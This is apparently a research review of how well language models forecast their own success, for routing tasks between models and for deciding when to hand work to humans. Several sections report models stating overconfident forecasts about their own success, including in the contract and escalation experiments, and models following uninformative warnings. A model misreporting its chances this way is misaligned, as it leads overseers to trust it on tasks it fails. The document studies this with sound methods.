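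The perfect router uses the outcomes, known only in hindsight, to pick the cheapest candidate that solves each problem. On MATH, it would send 87% of problems to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The probe router sent only 40% to that model, so it often used a stronger and more expensive model than necessary.

### What such a router needs

Each candidate model needs its own probe, trained on graded attempts by that model. At five answers per problem, the 6,000 training problems in MATH require 30,000 answers from each candidate, including any added later. The probes were also trained on mathematics problems much like the test problems, so the savings may not carry over to other work.

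Every candidate model must also process every prompt, because each probe uses its own model's activations. This adds little computation for short problems, since processing the prompt takes one pass through the model and a reasoning model may then write thousands of tokens. It would add more for a coding agent whose prompt includes a large set of files. Using probes also requires keeping all the models running and excludes commercial models whose activations are private.

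*LLM Router*, from NVIDIA, avoids the last two problems by reading activations only from separate open models. Qwen3.5-122B gave the best predictions for all 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.91. Reading the prompts this way added less than 1% to both cost and response time. The method still needed graded answers from every candidate model.

### Dividing a budget of attempts

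Forecasts can also help decide how many attempts each question gets. Yang and colleagues tested this for pass@k, where one right answer is enough. If each attempt succeeds with chance p, another attempt after the first k adds

gain = p(1 − p)^k

to the expected number of solved questions, since it helps only if the first k all failed. The method gives the next attempt to the question with the largest gain, updates that gain, and repeats until the budget runs out.

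Suppose there are six attempts for three questions.

| Question | p | Gain from first attempt | Gain from second | Gain from third | Attempts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0 |

This solves 1.93 questions on average, compared with 1.84 when each question gets two attempts. Most of the attempts go to the question of middling difficulty, because A hardly needs more and extra attempts at C would probably fail.

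With GPT-OSS-20B on 500 MATH problems, using a probe's forecasts to divide the budget solved more problems than dividing it equally, at every budget the researchers plotted. Using the model's stated forecasts worked about as well, and using its true success rates worked best. Across three models and two sets of problems, both kinds of forecast often but not always beat equal division. Forecasts with lower (better) Brier scores tended to produce better allocations.

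Having a model state a forecast can take about as much compute as an attempt at the task, which is a large share of the total when there is only enough compute for a few attempts. Getting a forecast from a probe takes less compute than generating one token.

### Routers that read only the question

Most published routers predict each model's success on a question from its results on other questions, not from activations or stated forecasts. They first convert the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes its meaning. The simplest method, nearest-neighbor lookup, then finds the graded questions with the most similar embeddings and picks the model that did best on them.

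Nearest-neighbor lookup is a simple routing method, but it is hard to beat. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points. Nearest-neighbor lookup averaged 76.95% accuracy, compared with 77.01% for the best method.

Results in *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggest why the methods are so similar. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) collects the averages below from that benchmark, for 20 small models on 15 sets of questions.

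| How the model is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
| Best single model for everything | 68.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% |
| Best single model for each set of questions | 73.1% |
| Perfect router | 91.6% |

Sending each question to the model that did best on the set it came from would beat every router. The routers therefore seem to recognize kinds of question, such as mathematics or code, and learn which model suits each. They add little information about which model will get an individual question right. On the 12% of questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, two of the best routers chose a successful model only 23% to 25% of the time. Choosing at random would have succeeded at most 15% of the time.

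When Lu and colleagues increased the routers' training set from 23,000 questions to 302,000 and used a larger embedding model trained specifically for routing, accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points. The routers were still about 13 points less accurate than a perfect router would be.

Part of the gap to a perfect router can't be closed. If ten models each have an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one will be right 99.9% of the time, so a perfect router scores 99.9%. Even a forecaster that knows every model's exact chance can do no better than 50%. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for a related bias from picking the best of several noisy results. When Lu and colleagues replaced single outcomes on their own benchmark with majority results over ten attempts, about 93% of the gap remained, so sampling luck explains only a small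 part of it.

### Do activations choose better than text?

Activations usually help a router choose a model, but how much they help depends on the models in the pool. *LLM Router* compared its activation-based router with several routers that use only text. The gains are in percentage points over the best single model.

| Models to choose from | Best single model | Gain, activations | Gain, best text-only router | Perfect router |
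|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 leading models of 2025 | 65.4% | 10.9 | 8.3 | 89.3% |
| 20 small models | 71.2% | 4.2 | 2.8 | 92.0% |
| 9 models of mixed size, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 82.2% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 89.4% |

In the mixed pool, the activation-based forecasts were much better, with an average AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.81 for the best text-only router, but they improved the choice of model by only 0.1 points. All nine models were right on 53% of the questions and all nine were wrong on 13%, so the choice of model affected only the cost on about two thirds of them.

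Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the probe router had a larger advantage over a text-only router. On MATH, the text-only router sent 94% of problems to the most expensive setting and reached 92.0% accuracy for $38.60, about three times the probe router's cost for the same accuracy. But the text-only router was a weak baseline, since the same method ranked 18th of the 20 with complete results in Lu and colleagues' comparison.

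*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test, which kept the routing methods fixed and changed only how the question was represented, using either a text embedding or the activations of one model of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B. The routers were tested on kinds of task absent from the training data and scored by accuracy minus weighted cost. On RouterBench, a collection of seven question sets, nearest-neighbor lookup scored 0.701 with activations and 0.662 with text embeddings, the latter matching the score from always using the best single model.

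The text embeddings failed because they matched new questions to old ones with a similar topic or format, which often didn't indicate which model would succeed. But text embeddings also reached 0.701 on RouterBench with a different routing method, which blended the models' average results across several kinds of task. Activations were still slightly better with that method, scoring 0.716 against 0.701 on RouterBench and 0.777 against 0.760 on a second benchmark.

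### Automatic routing in products

Model providers already route requests automatically. Li and colleagues name GPT-5 and HuggingChat Omni as products with real-time routing. In November 2026, *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026) reported a post by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI about Dots, the company's always-on ChatGPT agents. Dots will choose among models including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra for each task, and can use more than one, so users won't have to pick.

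A system can choose a model automatically without forecasting whether it will succeed. For example, a customer-service system may only need to recognize that "why did you charge me twice" is about billing. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes that the topic doesn't show whether the request is a routine lookup or a complicated dispute. It reports that most production systems therefore use embeddings to identify the topic and a separate signal to estimate difficulty.

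There is little independent evidence on commercial routers, and it is not encouraging. Li and colleagues tested one, OpenRouter's automatic router, and its average accuracy was 24.7% lower than that of GPT-5, the best single model in their pool. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenRouter chooses from its own list of models, which users can't change. The best research routers in the same test improved on GPT-5's accuracy by up to 4%, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost.

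### Why weak forecasts can be enough

Many routing mistakes waste money without changing the result. If both models would solve a task, or if neither would, the cheaper model is the better choice.

Sending a task to a model that is too weak is a more serious mistake, but where a computer can check the answer, the only penalty is a retry. With the small model that costs 0.1 and the large one that costs 1, trying the small model first and the large one only if it fails costs an average of 0.1 + (1 − p), where p is the small model's chance of success. This is cheaper than going straight to the large model whenever p is above 10%. The forecaster therefore only has to identify tasks that the small model is almost certain to fail. The decision is the same whether its chance of success is 40% or 70%, though retries take time.

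If nothing checks the answer, the user gets a wrong one whenever the chosen model fails, and the harm depends on how much less accurate the cheap models are than the strongest. On MATH, the five models that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested had an average accuracy of 89%, so choosing among them at random would lower accuracy by only about three points compared with always using the strongest. On the AIME, they averaged 57% and the strongest scored 93%, so a poor router could lose more than a third of the right answers that the strongest model would give.

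## Are they good enough to decide when to stop and call a human?

Models' forecasts aren't reliable enough to be the only basis for deciding when to call a human if failure would have serious consequences. In those cases, a task may be worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 90%, and models often forecast a chance that high for tasks they then fail. Handing over tasks whose forecasts fall below a cutoff set from past results can still reduce failures, but people then have to take over many tasks the model would have completed.

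### The threshold for attempting a task

Suppose a success gains 1, a failure loses 9, and handing the task to a person is worth 0.2 after paying for their time. If the model's chance of success is p, the average value of an attempt is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

The model should attempt a task only when its chance of success is above 92%, because only then is the expected value of trying more than the 0.2 from handing the task over. In general, the threshold is (L + H) / (G + L), where G is the gain from success, L is the loss from failure and H is the value of handing over.

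A model that forecasts 95% for tasks it completes 70% of the time would attempt them all and lose 2 per task on average, while handing them over would have gained 0.2. The same overconfidence would do no harm if a failure lost only 1 and handing over gained nothing, because the threshold would then be 50%, below both 70% and 95%. Overconfidence leads to a wrong decision only when the threshold lies between the true rate and the forecast. When a failure loses much more than a success gains, the threshold is near the top of the scale, where overconfident models put many of their forecasts. With the original payoffs, Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts averaged 99% on software tasks, would have lost about 6.8 per task.

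*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold from costs alone, as 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a person's time to the cost of an error. In the example, handing over costs 0.8 more than succeeding and failing costs 10 more, which again gives 92%. The paper also shows that a constant bias shifts the threshold by the same amount. A model that is always 25 points too optimistic will attempt every task with a true chance of success above 67%, and tasks just above 67% lose about 2.3 each on average.

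These formulas give a person's help the same value on every task, but people may also struggle with the tasks that the model would fail. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal et al., 2026) uses four payoffs, one for each combination of decision and outcome, so handing over can be worth less on those tasks.

### The burden on people

Suppose a model would fail 100 of 1,000 tasks. A forecaster that catches 80% of the failures and raises false alarms on 20% of the successes would flag 80 tasks correctly and 180 incorrectly. People would then handle 260 tasks, less than a third of which needed them, and the model would still attempt and fail 20.

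How much work this creates depends on the forecaster's AUROC. If forecasts for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of failures at a 20% false-alarm rate requires an AUROC of about 0.88. Stated forecasts mostly score between 0.5 and 0.75. At 0.70, catching the same 80 failures would cause 486 false alarms. The table uses the payoffs from the earlier example.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Failures that get through | Total value |
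|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt everything | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Hand over everything | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Forecaster with AUROC 0.70 | 566 | 20 | 347 |
| Forecaster with AUROC 0.88 | 260 | 20 | 592 |
| Perfect forecaster | 100 | 0 | 920 |

Even the weaker forecaster is useful here if someone sets its cutoff correctly, but more than half the work still goes to people. A better model doesn't reduce false alarms much. If that model failed only 10 tasks in 1,000, the stronger forecaster would still flag 206, and only 8 of those would be real failures. People who find that nearly every alarm is false may stop checking carefully.

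### Nine work contracts

Barkan and colleagues tested how models make this decision when failure costs them money. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one lost $1, and declining cost nothing, so a contract was worth accepting only if the chance of success was above 50%. The model estimated its chance of success on each contract, then accepted or declined. The prompt included earlier contracts and the results of those the model had accepted.

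The researchers used 271 problems that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Each model worked through all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable problems. Half the contracts were therefore solvable, so a model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that chose perfectly would earn $4.50 per sequence.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of those offered. GPT 4.1 kept accepting almost as many as before, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

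The models that learned did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and their AUROC improved only slightly. Declining contracts at random would have earned them nothing, so the profit came from using a ranking they mostly had from the start.

The models made sensible decisions given their own forecasts. Each model nearly always accepted contracts when its forecast chance of success was above some cutoff and declined them when it was below, as a somewhat risk-averse person trying to make money would. But the forecasts were too optimistic, and every model's average forecast stayed above 50% even after repeated failures. Risk aversion partly made up for this, which is why Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its forecasts.

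Models would probably find it harder to predict whether they will succeed at real work. The experiment left out problems that only some models could solve, and the prompt described failing an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence. The models ran with reasoning turned off.

### Should the model apply the threshold?

Models differ widely in how sure they need to be before they act. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then to act on the prediction or escalate to a person. The prompt included an accuracy figure for similar cases. They used the models' choices to estimate the accuracy at which each would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini but 91% for GPT-5-nano, and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B but 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

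Telling models how much worse an error is than escalating to a human helped some more than others. When the prompt said an error was four times as bad as escalating, a model should have escalated whenever its chance of being right was below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 64% of the time with this information, compared with 62% without it, and reached 79% when reasoning was also turned on. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 87% with the information and more reasoning.

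A warning can also change a model's decision without improving it. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, inserted a sentence at the end of a model's reasoning that expressed either confidence or doubt in its answer. The model then answered or called a tool for help. Across nine open models, doubt raised the share of tool calls by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with confidence. But only 42% of the changed decisions suited what the model could do unaided, 2 points more than if the changes had occurred on random problems. The inserted sentences contained no information about the problem, so the experiment suggests that the models would follow an inaccurate warning, but doesn't test the effect of accurate ones.

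Training can make models better at deciding when to delegate. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering a question, whether to solve it or delegate it. One version of Qwen3-4B, trained on explanations from a stronger model, chose correctly on 79.0% of mathematics questions. It could solve 81.8% of them, so it would have done better by attempting every question. Reinforcement learning raised correct choices to 87.8% without reducing the model's ability to solve problems. But a question counted as solvable if any of five attempts was right, and the training penalized attempting an unsolvable question no more than delegating a solvable one. A model trained this way would be too willing to attempt tasks where a single failure does serious harm.

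It is simpler to have ordinary software compare the forecast with a cutoff. The company can then change the cutoff when costs change, without retraining the model or relying on it to follow a new prompt.

### Setting the cutoff from results

In selective prediction, a system uses a score to decide which questions to answer. Coverage is the share it answers, and selective risk is the failure rate among those answers. The forecaster that handed over 260 of 1,000 tasks had a coverage of 74% and a selective risk of 2.7% (20 failures in 740 attempts).

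A stricter cutoff lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, lowers risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every cutoff gives a risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under the curve means a better score. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains why simpler measures mislead. Overall accuracy counts declining to answer as an error. Accuracy on answered questions does not account for lost coverage, so a system that correctly answered one easy question and declined the rest would score 100%.

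*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a formula for the benefit at a threshold τ:

benefit = coverage × (1 − risk − τ)

In the example, this is 0.74 × (0.973 − 0.92), or about 0.039. Multiplying by 10, the difference in value between a success and a failure, gives the forecaster's gain over handing every task to people, 0.39 per task. If the success rate among attempted tasks is below the threshold, the result is negative, and attempting more tasks at that rate increases the loss.

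The forecasts don't have to be calibrated for this to work. If tasks forecast at 98% actually succeed 92% of the time, the cutoff is 98%. But if even the tasks with the highest forecasts succeed less than 92% of the time, the right policy is to hand every task to a human.

Under a strict error limit, a model may be able to answer very few questions itself. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had to keep its error rate within 10% on a set of science questions. When its confidence came from average token probabilities, it could answer fewer than 1% of them. When it checked its own answers instead, it could answer 46%. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, self-checking still left about 40% of answers wrong when the model answered 80% of the questions. Both methods require a finished answer, so a forecast made beforehand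 would probably let the model answer fewer questions within the same error limit.

### Guarantees for asking for help

A cutoff that worked on past tasks may have worked partly by luck. Statistical methods can account for this and limit the failure rate on new tasks, under certain assumptions.

An early example for language models is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built for robots that follow spoken-style instructions. Told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, the robot should ask which. KnowNo works as follows:

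1. A language model lists four possible next steps and assigns a probability to each, and to a fifth option, "not listed here".
2. Beforehand, the researchers collect 400 scenarios with known right answers. Each gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right option, so a high score means the model did badly.
3. For a target of 85%, they take the 341st lowest of the 400 scores. If it is 0.8, the robot will keep every option with a probability of at least 0.2.
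4. In a new scenario, the robot acts if only one option remains. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

A new scenario's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the earlier 400. It therefore has at least a 341 in 401 chance, or 85%, of being no higher than the 341st score, which keeps the right option on the list. Ren and colleagues made the cutoff slightly stricter so that this guarantee holds for 99% of the sets of 400 scenarios they might have drawn.

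The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model's probabilities, but the amount of human help does. A robot could meet the 85% target by asking for help every time. At that target, the kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of scenarios with Google's PaLM-2L, and would have needed help in 86% with GPT-3.5.

The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. It assumes that new scenarios come from the same source as the 400, the person answers correctly, the text describes the scene accurately, and the robot can carry out its plan. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were correct, but only 76% of tasks succeeded, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. In sorting toy food, where the target was lower, at 75%, the robot completed 74% of tasks but asked for help at least once in 92% of them.

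Later methods control the failure rate among the answers that the system lets through. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates a cautious upper limit on the error rate at each cutoff and picks the most permissive cutoff whose limit meets the target. Strict targets require a lot of data. For example, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 accepted answers with no errors.

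An overall guarantee can also hide a bad result on one kind of task. A 5% failure rate could be 2% on nine tenths of the tasks and 32% on the rest. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by giving separate groups their own guarantees, but each group then needs enough examples of its own. None of these guarantees covers tasks that differ from the calibration examples.

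*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) extends the threshold rule to a model that updates its estimated chance of success as it works and can defer to a stronger model. How close the rule comes to the best possible policy depends on how well calibrated those estimates are. The experiments are mainly simulations, and the paper does not settle whether current models' token probabilities are calibrated well enough.

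### When stepping in makes things worse

Predicting failure accurately doesn't guarantee that intervening will help. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic model to predict whether an agent's run would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks left out of training. They let it intervene up to three times per run, by undoing the agent's last action or by adding a warning. The table gives the agent's success rates alone and with the best of four versions of the intervention.

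| Agent | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, with critic | GAIA, alone | GAIA, with critic | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 18.9% | 14.5% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 34.4% | 31.1% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 46.7% | 16.7% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

The critic never improved results on HotPotQA's factual questions or on GAIA, a set of 30 research tasks, and it made MiniMax's results much worse on both. Success rates rose only on ALFWorld's household chores, which the agents usually failed.

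To explain this, let p be the agent's normal failure rate, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

so intervening helps only when p is above d / (r + d). In a 50-task trial on ALFWorld, Qwen failed 89% of the time, and the critic rescued 12% of failing runs and ruined 56% of successful ones. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a trial before using any critic.

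On HotPotQA, nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. Undoing a single action could make it abandon a correct answer and start an unnecessary search.

The paper's results show that the critic's accuracy matters a good deal, although the paper concludes that it matters less than how well the agent handles being corrected. If the critic had intervened only on runs that would otherwise fail, success on HotPotQA would have risen by 4 to 8 points. Qwen scored 51% with the critic and 49% with random interventions at the same rate, which suggests that the critic was much less useful in live runs than its AUROC implied. Part of that AUROC may come from recognizing hard tasks, since the test runs came from only 21 tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues point out that recognizing hard tasks doesn't show which runs to interrupt.

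Handing a task to a person before the agent starts avoids disrupting good work. The same arithmetic applies, where r is the share of the model's failures that the person would complete and d is the share of its successes that the person would get wrong.

### Handing over in practice

The best field evidence comes from customer service, where systems usually hand over to a human during a conversation rather than before it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 647 workers on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. Alibaba let an AI agent handle only standardized problems, which made up 5.8% of chats. Even so, people took over from the agent in 65% of the 11,069 chats it started. The table compares these chats with similar ones that people handled from the beginning.

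| How the chat went | Share of AI chats | Duration | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent | 44.1% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +10% | −3 points (uncertain) | −0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

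Workers could rescue technical failures with extra time, but they did much worse once a customer was frustrated. In those chats, they replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to late handovers, which is a reason to forecast failure before a chat starts or soon after. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because all the chats in the frustrated group had already gone badly, while the matched human chats include some that went well.

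*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and expecting to fail was not among the listed reasons. Anthropic notes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

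Counting offers of human help can be misleading. In a live test of a customer assistant, *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) found that a new version offered to connect users to a person in 2.5% of responses, down from 9.6%. The share of users who reached a person barely changed, from 8.6% to 8.2%.

### Track records by type of task

A company could use the model's past success rate on each type of task instead of its self-forecasts. Suppose a model completes 95% of password resets and 70% of refund disputes. With the 92% threshold, it should handle the resets and pass the disputes to a human. If it forecasts 95% for every task, following its forecasts would mean attempting the disputes too, and losing 2 on each one on average.

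Track records have an advantage in calibration because they consist of actual results. They can also rank tasks well, as the difficulty and domain labels on LiveClawBench did. Even a single overall success rate can beat the odds a model states, as it narrowly did for GLM-5.2 on command-line tasks. But a track record gives every refund dispute the same forecast, including the few that the model would almost certainly complete.

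Models can use such records when they have them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to calculate expected costs from the accuracy figure in the prompt. It then made the right decision almost every time, but only about 84% of the time when they removed the figure and the model made up its own. The researchers used that same figure to define the right decision, so the result shows that the model could apply a record but doesn't show that the record was accurate. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), models decided whether to delegate jobs to a partner, using evidence such as the partner's earlier results. GPT-5.6 Sol made 10 errors in 972 decisions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 made 185.

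A policy can also ignore the model's stated confidence. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) tested one such policy by raising the model's reported confidence from 3% to 23% while holding the other evidence fixed, and the authority given to the AI didn't change. Ignoring stated confidence protects against overconfidence but also discards any useful information in the model's estimates.

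It makes more sense to combine the model's track record with its self-forecasts. The track record can set the starting estimate for each type of task, and self-forecasts can adjust it for individual tasks if past results show that they help. Rare or new types of task remain a problem for both methods. Even if the model never fails, it takes 36 successes to be 95% confident that its success rate is above 92%, so people would have to check or redo at least that many tasks of each type before trusting it with the rest.

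## Do the forecasts hold up when the tasks change?

Probes usually keep working on new questions of a familiar kind, but in a new field they often do little better than chance. When the programming language or benchmark changes, their performance falls somewhere in between. Stated forecasts need no training tasks, so they should lose less accuracy when the tasks change, but they are usually less accurate to begin with.

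### What can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the tasks used to fit a forecaster and the tasks it is used on later. The mildest kind is a shift to new questions in the same field, such as from general trivia to questions about cities. Moving to a new field, such as from trivia to mathematics, is a bigger change. In programming, the problems can stay the same while the language changes, or a new benchmark can change the topics, format and difficulty at once. The model can change too, through an update, fine-tuning or a different reasoning budget.

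Any of these changes can make the general level of the forecasts wrong, which recalibration can repair, or destroy their order, which it can't.

### How a probe fails when the information is still there

Suppose a model's pre-generation state is just two numbers. On trivia, the first number is high when the model is about to answer correctly, and the second is unrelated to success. On mathematics, it's the other way round. A probe trained on trivia puts all its weight on the first number, so its AUROC on mathematics is 0.5, even though the second number could be used to forecast success there.

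Real activations have thousands of numbers, and something similar seems to happen in them. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a very simple probe. They averaged a model's activations over the questions it got right, did the same for the questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages:

w = average when right − average when wrong

The forecast is how far a new question's activations lie along a direction, w. The directions calculated separately for several sets of questions each worked reasonably well on their own set, but most were nearly at right angles to each other. The main exceptions were the directions for questions about cities and about notable people, which were more alike.

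*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion from a different test. Probes that failed on a new dataset did well after training on it, so the information was still present but its relation to correctness had changed.

This is probably because different tasks are hard for different reasons. A factual question is easier if the model is familiar with the people and places in it. The difficulty of a long word problem probably depends more on the number of steps, and a model need not represent familiarity and the number of steps in the same direction.

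### From trivia to mathematics

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA for six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested the probes on other kinds of question. They compared the probes with the models' stated forecasts and with a predictor trained on TriviaQA that read only a text embedding of the question. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text predictor | Stated forecast |
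|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| When a notable person was born | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Who won an Olympic event | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The probe transferred well to new factual questions and even to simple sums, but on GSM8K no model's probe scored above 0.60. The trivia-trained forecaster that Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022 also did far better on arithmetic than on school mathematics. The difficulty therefore seems to come from problems that take several steps rather than from numbers as such.

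The models solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, which suggests they mostly answered without writing out their reasoning. A probe might transfer differently to problems where a model writes out its reasoning.

The text predictor was slightly better than the probe on trivia but worse on every new factual set, which shows that activations transfer better than this text embedding. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal about the model's own competence that the question's text lacks. But they didn't compare the activations with another model's, which they would have needed to do to show that the signal is about the model itself.

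### Within a field and across fields

Yang and colleagues ran a larger set of transfer tests, training a probe on each of seven datasets and testing it on all seven. The table shows some of the results as Brier scores against the model's success rate, where lower is better. The number in brackets is the score of a probe trained on the same dataset as the test.

| Trained on | Tested on | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
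|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | GSM8K | 0.038 (0.036) | 0.041 (0.038) | 0.032 (0.029) |
| GSM8K | MATH | 0.050 (0.037) | 0.068 (0.047) | 0.040 (0.022) |
| TriviaQA | SimpleQA | 0.040 (0.013) | 0.059 (0.031) | 0.089 (0.026) |
| SimpleQA | TriviaQA | 0.334 (0.110) | 0.426 (0.116) | 0.569 (0.103) |
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.138 (0.036) | 0.241 (0.038) | 0.027 (0.029) |
| GSM8K | SimpleQA | 0.604 (0.013) | 0.518 (0.031) | 0.863 (0.026) |

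Probes transferred fairly well between the two mathematics sets for all three models, but transfer across fields was erratic. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe trained on trivia did as well on GSM8K as the probe trained on GSM8K itself, but for the other two models it did much worse.

Transfer could fail badly even within a field. SimpleQA is a set of very hard factual questions, and the three models get only 2% to 4% right, compared with 49% to 65% on TriviaQA. Probes trained on SimpleQA did worse than chance on TriviaQA.

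Much of this damage probably comes from forecasts that are too high or too low on average. GPT-OSS-20B gets 96% of GSM8K right and 4% of SimpleQA. Forecasting 96% for every SimpleQA question would have given a Brier score between 0.84 and 0.88, so the probe trained on GSM8K, which scored 0.863, did about as well as always forecasting the GSM8K success rate. Yang and colleagues report only Brier scores for these tests, so the probe might still have tended to give higher forecasts to the questions the model got right. For a company in this position, recalibrating the probe on a few new results is worth trying before discarding it.

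### How fast the signal fades

Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to measure how quickly performance falls as the training data becomes less like the test data. They scored the probes by discarding the least confident answers first and tracking the quality of the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0, and a worse-than-random one scores below 0. The results below are for short-answer questions, with a small neural network that reads the middle layer as the probe.

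| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training questions | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Several other datasets, some from the same task | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| None (the model's probability for its own answer) | 0.57 | 0.64 |

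The model's own token probabilities, which need no training, beat this probe under every shift. But they are available only after the model has answered, so they can't serve as a forecast.

Most of these probes also read the answer. The closest to a forecast was a probe on the last token before the answer, which scored 0.46 on familiar data, 0.25 after training on several other datasets and 0.07 after a change of task. A probe that averaged over the answer's tokens scored 0.58, 0.29 and 0.25 on the same tests. Probes that read the model's state before the answer may therefore be especially fragile when the task changes, though most of these results come from a single training run and repeated runs varied noticeably.

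Tests on familiar tasks can hide how poorly a probe performs on new ones. Averaged over the two models, probes that read the answer scored 0.58 at the middle layer and 0.52 at the last layer on familiar data. When the task changed, the middle layer scored 0.25 and the last layer −0.05. The scores on familiar data would have given little reason to prefer the middle layer.

### New programming languages

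In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models attempt 454 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java, writing ten programs per problem in each language. The researchers trained probes on results in one language and tested them on different problems in another. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the languages.

| When the probe reads the activations | Qwen3-Coder-30B, same language | New language | GPT-OSS-20B, same language | New language |
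|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token, before any code | 0.891 | 0.755 | 0.720 | 0.669 |
| End of the finished code | 0.895 | 0.795 | 0.864 | 0.673 |
| While judging the finished code | 0.886 | 0.779 | 0.851 | 0.704 |

The first row is a true forecast. Its score drops by 0.136 for Qwen and 0.051 for GPT-OSS but remains well above chance for both. For GPT-OSS, waiting until the code is finished improves the prediction a great deal in a familiar language but hardly at all in a new one.

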